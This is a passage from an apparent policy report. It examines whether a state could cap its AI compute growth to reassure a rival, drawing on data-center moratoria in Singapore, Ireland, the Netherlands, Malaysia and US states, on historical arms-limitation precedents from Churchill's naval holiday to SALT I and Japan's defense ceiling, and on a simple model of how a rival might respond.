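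Small operators were harder to control. When Beijing cracked down on bitcoin mining, also in 2021, China's measured share of the world's mining power fell from over 40% to zero by July, according to researchers at Cambridge University, but was back above 20% by September. Many miners had probably kept running and hidden their locations. The largest AI data centers would be as easy to police as steel mills, but scattered clusters of chips might be hard to police, like bitcoin mines.

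### Limits in Asia and Europe

The limits governments have placed on data centers mostly protect power grids and water supplies. Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because power and water were scarce, and lifted the pause in January 2022. It then set quotas, and in 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators chosen by competition. In 2024 it announced another 300 megawatts, about a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts it already had. These quotas are the closest existing thing to a growth cap, because the government decides how many megawatts companies may add.

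Ireland restricted new data centers through grid connections. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider each data center's location, its ability to generate its own power and its willingness to use less when supplies were short. EirGrid, the national operator, then indicated that Dublin could take no new data centers until about 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, because sites that already had contracts used more of their contracted capacity. In December 2025 the regulator again allowed new data centers to connect if they could match their demand with their own generation or storage.

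In the Netherlands, Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centers in July 2019. When Amsterdam lifted its pause a year later, it set a power allowance of 670 megavolt-amperes (roughly megawatts) up to 2030. In February 2022 the national government halted new sites that exceeded 10 hectares and used at least 70 megawatts, except in two northern areas, and it later made the rule permanent. Meta had planned a much larger site in Zeewolde. The town council approved it in December 2021, but opponents won the local election three months later, and Meta dropped the plan that summer.

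Malaysia tightened its rules without stopping growth. *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (Reuters, in The Star, September 2025) reports that a vetting committee set up in 2024 in Johor, the state next to Singapore, rejected about 30% of data center applications by the end of that year. In July 2025 the national government began requiring permits to export American AI chips. *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Johor later banned two types of data center that use extreme amounts of water.

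By October 2026, a Malaysian task force formed in February 2025 had approved 27 data-center projects worth 226 billion ringgit (more than $50 billion), according to The Star's *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force* (2026). Johor had about 370 megawatts of data-center capacity running at the end of 2024. A consultancy's estimate implies about 875 megawatts by mid-2026, with plans for 7,000. The government plans further rules, and Xinhua's *Malaysia unveils circular economy framework, moves to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that a data-center bill should reach the cabinet in 2027.

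### Where the building went

Much of the construction that Singapore turned away moved across the strait to Johor. According to AsiaOne, Johor gained $35 billion of investment from the pause, including money from Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba. Johor's planned capacity is now more than twenty times the 300 megawatts that Singapore promised to add.

The pattern has since started to repeat. When Malaysia became stricter, an analyst at the property firm Savills saw more investors asking about Thailand. In September 2026 Thailand froze approval of more than 117 projects and asked the builders of 49 others to pause voluntarily, according to TechRepublic's *Thailand Asks 49 Data Centers to Pause* (2026). Thailand had only 35 data centers running. A complaint about a site beside a hospital had shown that developers could seek planning permission for data centers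 as warehouses, according to The Next Web's *Thailand halted more data centres than it has running*. Developers could get around a national cap that relied on planning categories in the same way.

No rival government is known to have seen any of these limits as strategic restraint. Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands were not competing to lead in AI, and much of the compute they turned away belonged to foreign companies that could build elsewhere. Industry insiders and analysts quoted in the Reuters report saw Malaysia's slowdown mainly as an obstacle to China's access to American chips. The United States had pressed Malaysia to close that route, so China had little reason to see the slowdown as Malaysian restraint.

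Malaysia also shows how another state can control a country's growth. Its data-center and cloud projects attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in the first nine months of 2026. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the American restrictions of November 2026 then threatened projects that depend on Chinese customers. If Malaysia now promised to limit growth, it would be hard to tell its restraint from the effect of the American restrictions.

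### The federal moratorium bill

A U.S. bill proposes a national limit, though its aims are domestic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). Congress has not passed it, and S&P Global (2026) thought its sweeping scope and vague plan suggested theatrics.

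The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading data centers that run AI at scale. It would also cover any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips use. Its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones would probably count as an upgrade. This would close the main loophole in a power cap, which is that companies can add compute without using more power. They could still buy and store chips.

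The moratorium would end only when Congress passed laws on the safety of AI products, workers' share of the gains and the effects of data centers on communities, and expressly lifted it. None of these conditions depends on what China does. The Energy Department could inspect sites and issue subpoenas, and it would publish quarterly reports on each data center's energy use. A foreign government could use those reports to check its satellite estimates.

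The bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which could undo any reassurance. Unless China adopted similar legislation, it would face a broader chip embargo along with the American freeze, and its officials could easily see the whole package as hostile.

### State pauses and local votes

States have moved faster than Congress. On 14 July 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, stopped the state's environmental regulator from issuing discretionary permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. The law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until officials finish an environmental study. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but her order sets no deadline. Projects can continue if they need only local approval or had complete applications before the order.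 The legislature had already passed a stricter bill with a 20-megawatt threshold, but Hochul had not signed it when she issued the order.

In September, Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, paused data-center projects on state land until July 2027 (Porter, *Gov. Kotek pauses data center projects on state land until 2027*, 2026). A month later, she extended the pause to environmental permits. The small town of Umatilla, which has about a fifth of the state's data-center sector, responded by declaring a state of emergency over lost tax revenue and authorising its manager to seek legal remedies. Heatmap News knew of no earlier case of a town threatening to sue over a statewide pause (*A First-Of-Its-Kind State of Emergency*, 2026). Texas halted new grid connections for data centers pending an audit by its grid operator (McGuireWoods, *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry*,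 2026).

In the November elections, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Only one town voted in favour of data centers. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) counts 13 states and reports that several of the Ohio measures passed with more than 70% of the vote. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

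These refusals have been small compared with the national build-out. McGuireWoods estimates that local governments had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by August. Even if companies abandoned all of these projects, the loss would equal about 6% of what analysts expect Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to invest in 2027 alone. A developer blocked in Ohio can apply in another state, and companies can keep adding chips at existing sites.

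Towns and states also cannot make promises to China on the country's behalf. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and no governor can control what happens in the other 49 states. A national commitment would need one authority that could count the whole country's compute and block new projects anywhere in it.

The Trump administration opposes robust regulation of AI and has resisted limits on data centers. In July 2025 Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for them, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (2026). The day after Hochul's order, he called her order a "terrible decision" and demanded that she reverse it. She refused within hours, according to Stan's *Trump calls New York's data centre pause a 'terrible decision'* (2026). Trump has little direct power to force her. When he asked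 his advisers in December 2025 to propose a law overriding state AI rules, he told them to leave most state rules on data-center infrastructure alone.

Beijing would learn less about American aims from a national cap announced after these votes, because the president might only be giving way to voters. But local opposition might also make the cap last longer, because people who fear higher electricity bills would object to lifting it even if they cared nothing about reassuring China.

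### What could undo a cap

Executive orders are the easiest commitments to reverse. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025, and he dropped the AI Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply with it. Elections can change state policy just as quickly. Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* reports that Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centers in April 2026. The governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has called for one.

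A condition in a building permit or grid contract binds one site, and if the regulator and the company both want to relax it, they can often do so with little public attention. The physical limit lasts longer than the legal one. If the utility never built the substation, the company might wait years for the electricity even after its contract stopped limiting its power.

A statute is harder to remove, because repeal needs both houses of Congress and usually 60 of the 100 senators. The clause in the Sanders bill that requires an express repeal adds little, since a later Congress could repeal the clause too. But a president can leave a law unenforced. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok to sell it or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then declined to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale.

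Ratifying a treaty takes the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but American presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after six months' notice. Congress has since tried to prevent this for NATO with a 2023 law that forbids a president to leave without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested it. The most durable American cap would probably be a treaty with a similar restriction on withdrawal, backed by a statute requiring a licence for every large purchase of AI chips.

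Companies would challenge even that in court. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. A cap that lasted many years, or stopped companies from using buildings they had already paid for, would give them a stronger claim.

Companies would also lobby. According to Ruddock, Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent millions on the 2026 elections and achieved little. Companies may have more influence in private negotiations over exemptions, where the details of a cap matter a great deal and few voters are watching.

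Writing a cap into law would reassure a rival less in China's case. The Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts, and it can change course abruptly, as when it dropped most of its Covid controls within weeks in late 2022. The US government would have more reason to trust inspectors, or chips held in another country, than a Chinese law.

In either country, repealing the cap would not add compute immediately, because companies that had obeyed a construction limit would still have to build the data centers. If they had kept finished buildings empty and chips in storage, they could add compute much faster. A notice period would help the rival only if the cap also covered those reserves.

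### Could companies slow down together?

Companies could try to avoid legislation by agreeing among themselves to build less. In the United States, this could be a crime. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat an agreement among competitors that does nothing but limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. An agreement to build fewer data centers would restrict the supply of computing and raise its price. Executives who make such illegal agreements can go to prison for up to ten years.

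A safety motive would not be a sufficient defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a National Society of Professional Engineers rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society had argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court held, in effect, that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that an industry could not exempt itself by arguing that competition was harmful.

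Each company is still allowed to slow down on its own, and competitors are allowed to jointly ask the government to cap them all. If Congress passed a cap, they could obey it without making an illegal agreement among themselves. Another option is the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against antitrust lawsuits. China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans agreements to limit output, with exemptions for public purposes such as saving energy.

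A pact between American and Chinese companies could be subject to both countries' competition laws. Regulators would also have reason to suspect whoever proposed it, since companies that already owned many chips would profit from the higher rents.

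## What do past limits on the pace of a build-up show?

No state has capped its AI compute to reassure a rival, but between 1912 and 1976 governments several times offered or accepted limits on how fast they would add battleships, materials for nuclear weapons or missile launchers, or increase their defense budgets. Parliamentary debates, treaties and declassified messages show what these limits required states to give up, who could check them and how rivals reacted.

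### Churchill's naval holiday

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany were racing to build battleships. Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, told Parliament in March 1912 that Britain would slow down if Germany did. If Germany skipped the three battleships he expected it to start in 1913, Britain would skip the five it planned in response. He publicly repeated this offer of a "naval holiday" in March and October 1913, and according to the International Churchill Society (2015) he also pressed for negotiations in private.

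The holiday would have stopped the two countries from starting new battleships for a year. Each could have checked the other without inspectors, because battleships took two or three years to build in well-known shipyards and legislators voted the money in public. Idle shipyards would have hurt Britain, but the treasury's savings would have partly offset the loss.

A pause would also have preserved Britain's lead. The Spectator (1913) reported in March that Britain planned to build 25 battleships over six years to Germany's 14, and would add two more for every extra German ship. Under the October offer, Britain would delay four ships if Germany delayed two (The Spectator, 1913). Even if both countries had cancelled those ships, Britain would have built 21 to Germany's 12.

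Germany refused. The Kaiser had replied in 1912 that such an arrangement was possible only between allies. According to *A Naval Holiday*, a 1913 press report, a leading Conservative newspaper in Berlin responded to the October offer by calling the idea "not worthy of serious discussion" and insisting that Germany's fleet had nothing to do with England. The report also described a growing belief in Berlin that Churchill was seeking personal popularity.

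A few German newspapers suspected a trick when Churchill proposed a pause in building, because he had already said that British shipyards were too full to take on more ships. The accusation came up in a March 1913 debate recorded in Hansard (1913), the official report of Parliament, where a Conservative member asked Churchill to explain that the congestion affected only ships already on order. A country that capped its compute during a chip shortage would invite the same suspicion.

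By February 1914 Germany had not slowed its naval build-up. Churchill told Parliament that a German law of June 1912 had added three battleships and two small cruisers to the program (Hansard, 1914). The failure of his proposal doesn't show how Germany would have responded if Britain had paused first, because he never offered to do so. The proposal required nothing of Britain unless Germany accepted it, so it gave German leaders little evidence about British aims.

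### Ten years without new battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began a new naval race, which they ended with a treaty signed in Washington in February 1922. They agreed with France and Italy to abandon their programs for capital ships, the largest warships, and to build only the replacements the treaty allowed (UK Foreign Office, 1924). With a few exceptions, no country could start a replacement until November 1931. A second treaty in 1930 extended the halt through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

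The Washington treaty also limited each navy's stock of capital ships. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). These limits fixed the balance between the fleets, and the building halt kept the five navies from replacing old ships with much stronger ones.

Unlike Churchill's offer, the treaty required governments to give up ships they had already spent money on. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, told the conference that his country had spent more than $330 million on 15 capital ships still under construction. The United States finished two of them as battleships, converted two into aircraft carriers and gave up the other 11. But it also avoided the cost of completing and running those 11, which Congress was already reluctant to pay. A suspicious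 rival could have argued that some of them would not have been finished even without the treaty.

The treaty had no inspectors. Governments had to tell each other which ships they would replace and when they authorised and began the new ones, and a battleship was too big to hide. A ship's size was harder to check than its existence, and Italy and Japan later built cruisers considerably heavier than the 10,000 tons they declared.

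Japanese leaders disagreed about what the limits meant. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted fewer ships than the Americans because the treaty would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat. Japan could not have won an unlimited race against a much larger economy. Other officers thought it humiliating that the treaty gave Japan only three tons of capital ships for every five it gave the United States or Britain, and their view gradually prevailed. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty, which expired two years later.

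Navies also put their effort into cruisers, because the treaty did not limit their number. It did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, and navies began building many of exactly that size. The first two French "treaty cruisers" had almost no armor, as the history site Weapons and Warfare notes. A conference in Geneva failed to limit cruiser numbers in 1927, and the United States, Britain and Japan agreed on limits only in 1930.

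The most important substitution was into aircraft carriers. The treaty set a generous cap on their total tonnage and let governments finish some half-built capital ships as carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* all began this way. The treaty stopped the race in capital ships, which mattered most in 1922, but navies went on to develop carriers, which proved more valuable than battleships in the Second World War. A cap on AI compute would face the same risk if better algorithms became more important than chips.

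### Osgood's plan for lowering tension

Churchill waited for Germany to agree, and the Washington treaty needed a conference. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method that required neither prior agreement nor a conference, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT). According to a Macmillan psychology textbook, the method addresses the problem that people's judgments harden in a crisis and communication becomes difficult just when they most need to cooperate.

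Osgood thought a friendly move could offer a way out of the arms race, because each side in the Cold War had copied the other's hostile moves and might copy a friendly one too. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a student newspaper's report of a talk he gave to a peace group, describes one encouraging exchange. The Soviet Union had made a concession over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane it had shot down, and President Kennedy had repeated that U-2 spy flights over Soviet territory had ended.

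His book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) gave rules for such exchanges. A state announces a small step in advance, explains that it is part of a plan to reduce tension, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own choosing. The state carries out its step on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing. The step should be easy to check. The state continues with other small steps for some time, takes larger ones if the rival responds, and resists firmly if the rival tries to exploit them. No step should weaken the state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

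A growth cap could follow most of these rules. A government could lower its permitted growth rate slightly each quarter, publish the results and invite any form of reply. The last rule is harder to apply because nobody knows how much compute a state would need to be safe from a rival's breakout. A nuclear power, by contrast, can give up other weapons and still deter an attack if it keeps enough submarines at sea.

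### The thaw of 1963

Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. In a speech on 10 June 1963, he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his country would stop producing strategic bombers. The two governments set up a direct communications link that month, and in August they signed a treaty banning all but underground nuclear tests. In October Kennedy approved the sale of wheat to the Soviet Union.

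The sociologist Amitai Etzioni studied the exchange in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He found that the Soviets had answered American gestures and that the gestures had opened the way to negotiated agreements, which partly supported the theory. The test was incomplete because the exchange slowed in the autumn, as critics in Congress and allied governments grew uneasy, and Kennedy died in November.

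Neither government had given up anything it badly needed. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the year before, and both countries were relying less on bombers and more on missiles. The test ban also let them move testing underground, where the United States conducted about 700 more tests.

Other causes could also explain the thaw. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders eight months before Kennedy's speech, and Khrushchev's quarrel with China gave him a reason to improve relations with Washington. The events of 1963 are consistent with Osgood's theory, but they cannot show that the gestures would have worked between governments less eager to reduce tensions.

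### Cutting nuclear materials in parallel

In 1964 the same two governments tried restraint in producing the materials for nuclear weapons. These weapons need either plutonium, which is made in reactors, or highly enriched uranium, so cutting the output of both slows the growth of the arsenal a state could build.

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson said the United States would cut its production of enriched uranium by 25% and close four plutonium reactors. On 20 April he announced further cuts over four years, bringing the total reductions to 20% for plutonium and 40% for enriched uranium, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. Khrushchev announced Soviet reductions on the same day. Britain, which had already stopped enriching uranium for its own weapons, joined in general terms.

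President Johnson himself said the American cuts fell on surplus production. At *The President's News Conference* (1964) three days later, he said that the United States had cut back "unneeded nuclear materials" on its own initiative, and that the announcements were not an agreement of any kind. He called the policy "restraint by mutual example". The United States had far more capacity than it needed. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, cites an estimate that American plants in 1960 were making enough material for more than 7,000 weapons a year.

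Officials had also left open the possibility of restarting the closed reactors. According to the U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* from January 1964, Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, said the country might later want to do this to make electricity or more weapons material. Those at the meeting agreed that this was consistent with the president's statement. The notes also record that two of the four reactors were old.

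Khrushchev promised less in his *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*. He gave no figure for the uranium cut because he wanted to base it on the total output of the NATO countries, and he knew nothing about France's plans. His one concrete promise was to stop building two large plutonium reactors. He told Johnson that this was "not a disarmament measure", though he thought the same method of mutual example could lead to troop reductions in Germany.

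The United States cut its production of material for nuclear weapons much further than it had promised. Late in Johnson's presidency, Seaborg reported in his *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission* that seven of the country's 14 plutonium reactors had closed and that production of uranium-235, the isotope used in weapons, had fallen by two-thirds. He also advised Johnson against calling for a complete end to production without further study. His agency had been willing to make these cuts, but it did not want to lose the right to increase production again.

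The Soviet record is mixed. *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* (Podvig, 2011) lists no plutonium reactors of the main Soviet type built after 1965, which fits Khrushchev's promise. But Soviet capacity to enrich uranium kept growing. Podvig's figures imply that capacity at Novouralsk, one of the four Soviet enrichment plants, more than tripled between 1962 and 1971, from about 1.8 million to 6.2 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) a year.

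The extra capacity does not prove that Khrushchev broke his word. The same plants made fuel for submarines and power stations, and Podvig estimates that about a third of their enrichment work before 1988 went to uses other than weapons. But Diakov (2011) points out in *The History of Plutonium Production in Russia* that the Soviet Union continued to make highly enriched uranium until 1988 and never declared how much weapons material it had produced. Outsiders still cannot say whether it cut uranium production for weapons in 1964.

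They could not check at the time either. The Americans offered to let foreigners verify some of their reactor closures, although one of the four reactors closely resembled others that would stay open, so inspecting it could have revealed secrets. The January meeting decided that inspectors would only stand in the doorway to see whether anyone was working, or monitor the electricity going in. According to the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, Khrushchev's reply ignored the offer, and his ambassador said that traditional Soviet policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament".

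Reactions abroad varied by country. Johnson's advisers told him that the world had generally received the news well and that the Indians liked it. The French found it unsatisfactory. The gesture reassured the Soviet Union but confirmed China's suspicion. China announced that the Soviet Union had been taken in and that the United States was siding with Khrushchev in his dispute with Beijing.

The parallel cuts succeeded where a more ambitious American proposal had failed. From 1957 the United States repeatedly proposed that both countries stop making nuclear materials for weapons altogether. Burr's documents show why Moscow refused. The American secretary of state argued in 1960 that the halt would preserve a tenfold American lead in stockpiles, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff calculated in 1961 that a halt two years later would leave a threefold lead. The Soviet ambassador Semyon Tsarapkin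 asked why his country should accept when the Americans had been producing for five years longer. In 1964 each government chose the size of its own cut, so neither had to agree to stay behind, but this also allowed Khrushchev to promise almost nothing.

### Fewer new launchers, more warheads

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). It froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles, counting those already under construction. Either side could add submarine missile launchers, up to a ceiling, only by dismantling older launchers. The agreement was to last five years, and the Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action that limited competition while negotiators worked on something more lasting.

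The freeze restrained the Soviet Union much more than the United States. The United States had not added to its 1,054 land-based missiles since 1967, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. American briefing notes from that month, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), acknowledged that the United States had "no plans or prospects" for more launchers on land, so its promise, like Russia's under the Kyoto Protocol, did not require it to change its plans.

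The Soviet Union gave up more, though nobody outside Moscow knew how long it would have kept building. It also kept more launchers, about 1,600 on land. Critics in Washington considered this a dangerous concession, and Congress asked that any later treaty set equal limits for the two countries. But according to the briefing notes, the alternative to a freeze was an even larger Soviet lead.

The United States had another reason to accept fewer launchers. It was fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. It had developed this technology, called MIRV, about five years before the Soviet Union, according to the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties*. The briefing notes projected that this would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman missile force from about 1,100 to 2,100 without any new silos. The agreement did not limit warheads or bombers, according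 to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

The Soviet Union then also put multiple warheads on its missiles, and by the mid-1980s its roughly 1,400 land-based missiles carried more than 6,000 warheads. The freeze on launchers did not cause this growth, since the United States had deployed its first MIRVs in 1970. But it slowed only the growth in launchers, which were already becoming less important, and it gave each side more reason to put extra warheads on the launchers it had.

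The negotiators froze launchers partly because launchers were easier to verify. Satellites could photograph a missile silo but could not see how many warheads a missile carried. According to the American notes, Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the production and deployment of MIRVs but refused the inspections needed to check such a ban. The Americans also had little wish to give up a technology in which they led.

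A limit on the megawatts of AI data centers would have the same weakness as the limit on silos, because companies could keep putting better chips into the same buildings.

### Japan's one percent

In 1976 Japanese Prime Minister Takeo Miki limited defense spending to about 1% of gross national product. The Diplomat (2022) argues that the number had no military rationale and that its diplomatic purpose was to reassure East Asian neighbors that Japan had occupied or attacked a generation earlier. The limit also suited domestic politics. Air University's *Japan's Self-Imposed One Percent* describes it as a way to protect Japan's policy of putting economic growth before arms when Washington wanted it to spend more.

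Japan's ceiling on defense spending required little change at first because, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Limit on defense troubles Japan* notes, the country had already stayed within it for more than a decade. Anyone could check compliance against the published budget, though the official figure left out military pensions, which NATO members count. The main drawback was criticism from Japan's ally, the United States. American officials thought Japan spent far too little to defend its own sea lanes, and members of Congress complained that a country with a $30 billion trade surplus was getting a free ride.

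A fixed share of a growing economy also allowed a lot of growth. Japanese defense spending rose by more than 7% a year under the 1% ceiling, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Breaking defense taboos*. At that rate a budget doubles in about ten years. By the mid-1980s Japan had the world's second-largest economy, so even 1% paid for substantial armed forces. A promise to take no more than a certain share of the world's new AI chips would have the same weakness.

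In January 1987 the government of Yasuhiro Nakasone dropped the 1% ceiling. Defense spending rose from 0.997% to 1.004% of national product, about $89 million above the old ceiling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Not Looking for Military Power, Officials Say in Defense of Budget*. Yuko Kurihara, who headed the defense agency, complained that people had forgotten Miki's words "for the time being" and "about", and believed that Japan would become a military giant if it exceeded 1% even slightly. The cabinet replaced the ceiling with a limit of 18.4 trillion yen over five years.

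Some Asian neighbors criticized the decision because they feared a revival of Japanese militarism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan's Defense Budget Will Slip Below 1% of Gross National Product*. Their reaction to such a tiny increase suggests that the ceiling mattered to them, but it had not removed their fears while it was in force. In 1982 China and South Korea protested angrily over reports that Japanese textbooks were softening the record of the war. Japan also had a pacifist constitution, no nuclear weapons and an alliance that gave the United States influence over its forces, so it is impossible to say how much the ceiling itself reassured its neighbors.

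Japan's restraint lasted much longer than the rule. By 1990 defense spending was falling back below 1% because the economy was growing faster than the budget. The ceiling then remained as an unwritten limit until December 2022, when, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the government pledged to raise defense spending to 2% by fiscal 2027, according to *Japan Targets 2% Defense Spending* on the Japanese news site nippon.com. According to The Diplomat, the new target was also partly meant to show NATO countries that Japan was now ready to fight.

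### Weapons do not earn money

These governments were limiting things that cost them money. Battleships and missile silos have no customers, so a government saves money when it stops building them, even if shipyards and their workers lose income. A severe cap on American compute could cost data-center owners and their customers around $200 billion a year, by the rough estimate given earlier. None of the five cases shows whether a government would accept such a loss to reassure a rival.

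In one of the cases, growing civilian demand made it harder to infer an owner's intentions from the size of its uranium plant. Uranium plants had few commercial customers in 1964, but by the end of 1988 the Soviet Union had sold Western Europe about a tenth of all the enrichment work its plants had done.

An economic objection can also hide a military one. In 1958, when the Americans proposed halting the production of nuclear materials, British officials replied that even a temporary shutdown "could spell economic ruin for the UK", because the country desperately needed electricity. Burr thinks the more basic motive was to protect Britain's own weapons program. The British soon said they could accept a halt with proper verification if Washington gave them enough material to finish their weapons. If the American or Chinese government refused a compute cap for the sake of its AI industry, a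 rival would likewise have to consider whether the refusal had a military motive.

Compute can also grow much faster than battleship fleets did. Churchill's holiday would have delayed four ships for a year in a navy that had about 30 modern battleships and battlecruisers by August 1914. If a country's compute would otherwise grow 2.6-fold in a year, a one-year halt in growth would leave it with 38% of what it would have had. A short pause would therefore be a much larger sacrifice in compute than in battleships, and a government that secretly kept building could gain a much larger advantage in the same time.

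## Would a rival match the cap, exploit it or dismiss it?

A rival that learns of a growth cap can match it by slowing its own build-out, or exploit it by building on while the other state holds back. It can also dismiss the cap as a trick, or as a slowdown that would have happened anyway. Exploiting and dismissing look alike from outside because the rival keeps building in both cases. But a rival that exploits the cap, and whose officials believe it shows restraint, might accept a better offer, while one whose officials don't believe this stays afraid.

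### When does matching pay?

A simple model with invented numbers distinguishes between matching the cap, exploiting it and dismissing it. A state caps its growth for one year, then renews the cap each year only if its rival has also slowed down. The rival gains *B* a year if the state's slowdown is real, and it thinks the probability of that is *p*. The rival loses *C* a year by slowing down in return. It values each year's gains at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's, and an open race counts as zero.

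A rival that matches every year expects *pB − C* each year, or (*pB − C*)/(1 − *δ*) in total. A rival that keeps building collects *pB* in the first year and nothing afterwards. Matching is the better choice if

C < δpB

With *B* = 10, *δ* = 0.9 and a rival that is 90% sure of the cap, matching is worthwhile for the rival if it costs less than 8.1 a year. At a cost of 9, the rival exploits the cap by benefiting from it in the first year and then letting it lapse. If the rival's confidence drops to 50%, the limit falls to 4.5, and a rival with a cost of 6, which would have matched at 90%, dismisses the cap.

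If the cap did not depend on the rival's conduct, the rival would keep the benefit whatever it did, and in this model matching the cap would never be in its interest. A real government might still slow down for its own reasons, such as fear of losing control of its own AI systems.

### The view from Beijing and Washington

China might give up little by matching an American cap, since export controls and weak domestic production already slow its compute growth. The obstacle is that Chinese officials would doubt the cap was a sign of restraint. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, so Chinese officials would see the United States slowing China much more than itself.

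Chinese commentary suggests how officials in Beijing might explain an American cap. According to Asia Times, state media and commentators said that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was gaining an advantage. They expected more American controls whatever the talks produced, and thought the controls would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. On that view, a cap would look like weakness or a temporary pause.

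China also has few ways to exploit a cap by speeding up, because it can already use nearly every advanced chip it can get. But the chips that American companies gave up would go to other buyers, some of whom rent computing power to Chinese firms. An American government that wanted to prevent this would tighten controls on chip sales and rentals when it announced the cap. That would protect the American lead but lower the Chinese government's *p*, which the cap was meant to raise.

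If China made the promise instead, Washington would probably dismiss it. American officials would assume that Chinese companies could not have bought or made the chips anyway. Trump has also said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). A Chinese offer to open data centers to inspectors or to account for smuggled chips would tell American officials more, because they don't already have that information.

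### Equal percentages or equal additions

Even two governments that trusted each other would have to agree on what counts as matching. Suppose a leader has 70 units of compute and a follower has 10. They could let both stocks grow by 30% a year, or let each country add 10 units a year.

| | Leader | Follower | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 70 | 10 | 7 | 60 |
| After one year, both grow 30% | 91 | 13 | 7 | 78 |
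| After one year, both add 10 | 80 | 20 | 4 | 60 |
| After five years, both grow 30% a year | 260 | 37 | 7 | 223 |
| After five years, both add 10 a year | 120 | 60 | 2 | 60 |

In the first year the two formulas limit total growth about equally, since the total rises from 80 units to 104 under equal percentages and to 100 under equal additions. But they divide the new chips very differently. Under equal percentages the leader installs 21 new units and the follower 3. Under equal additions the follower doubles its stock while the leader grows by only 14%.

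The leader prefers equal percentages because they preserve its 7-to-1 lead in compute. In Gan's model, research capacity rises with the square root of compute, so the leader could do research about 2.6 times as fast as the follower. If both countries added the same amount of compute each year, the leader would be only 2 times as fast after one year and 1.4 times after five. The leader could also argue that it already gives up far more chips than the follower.

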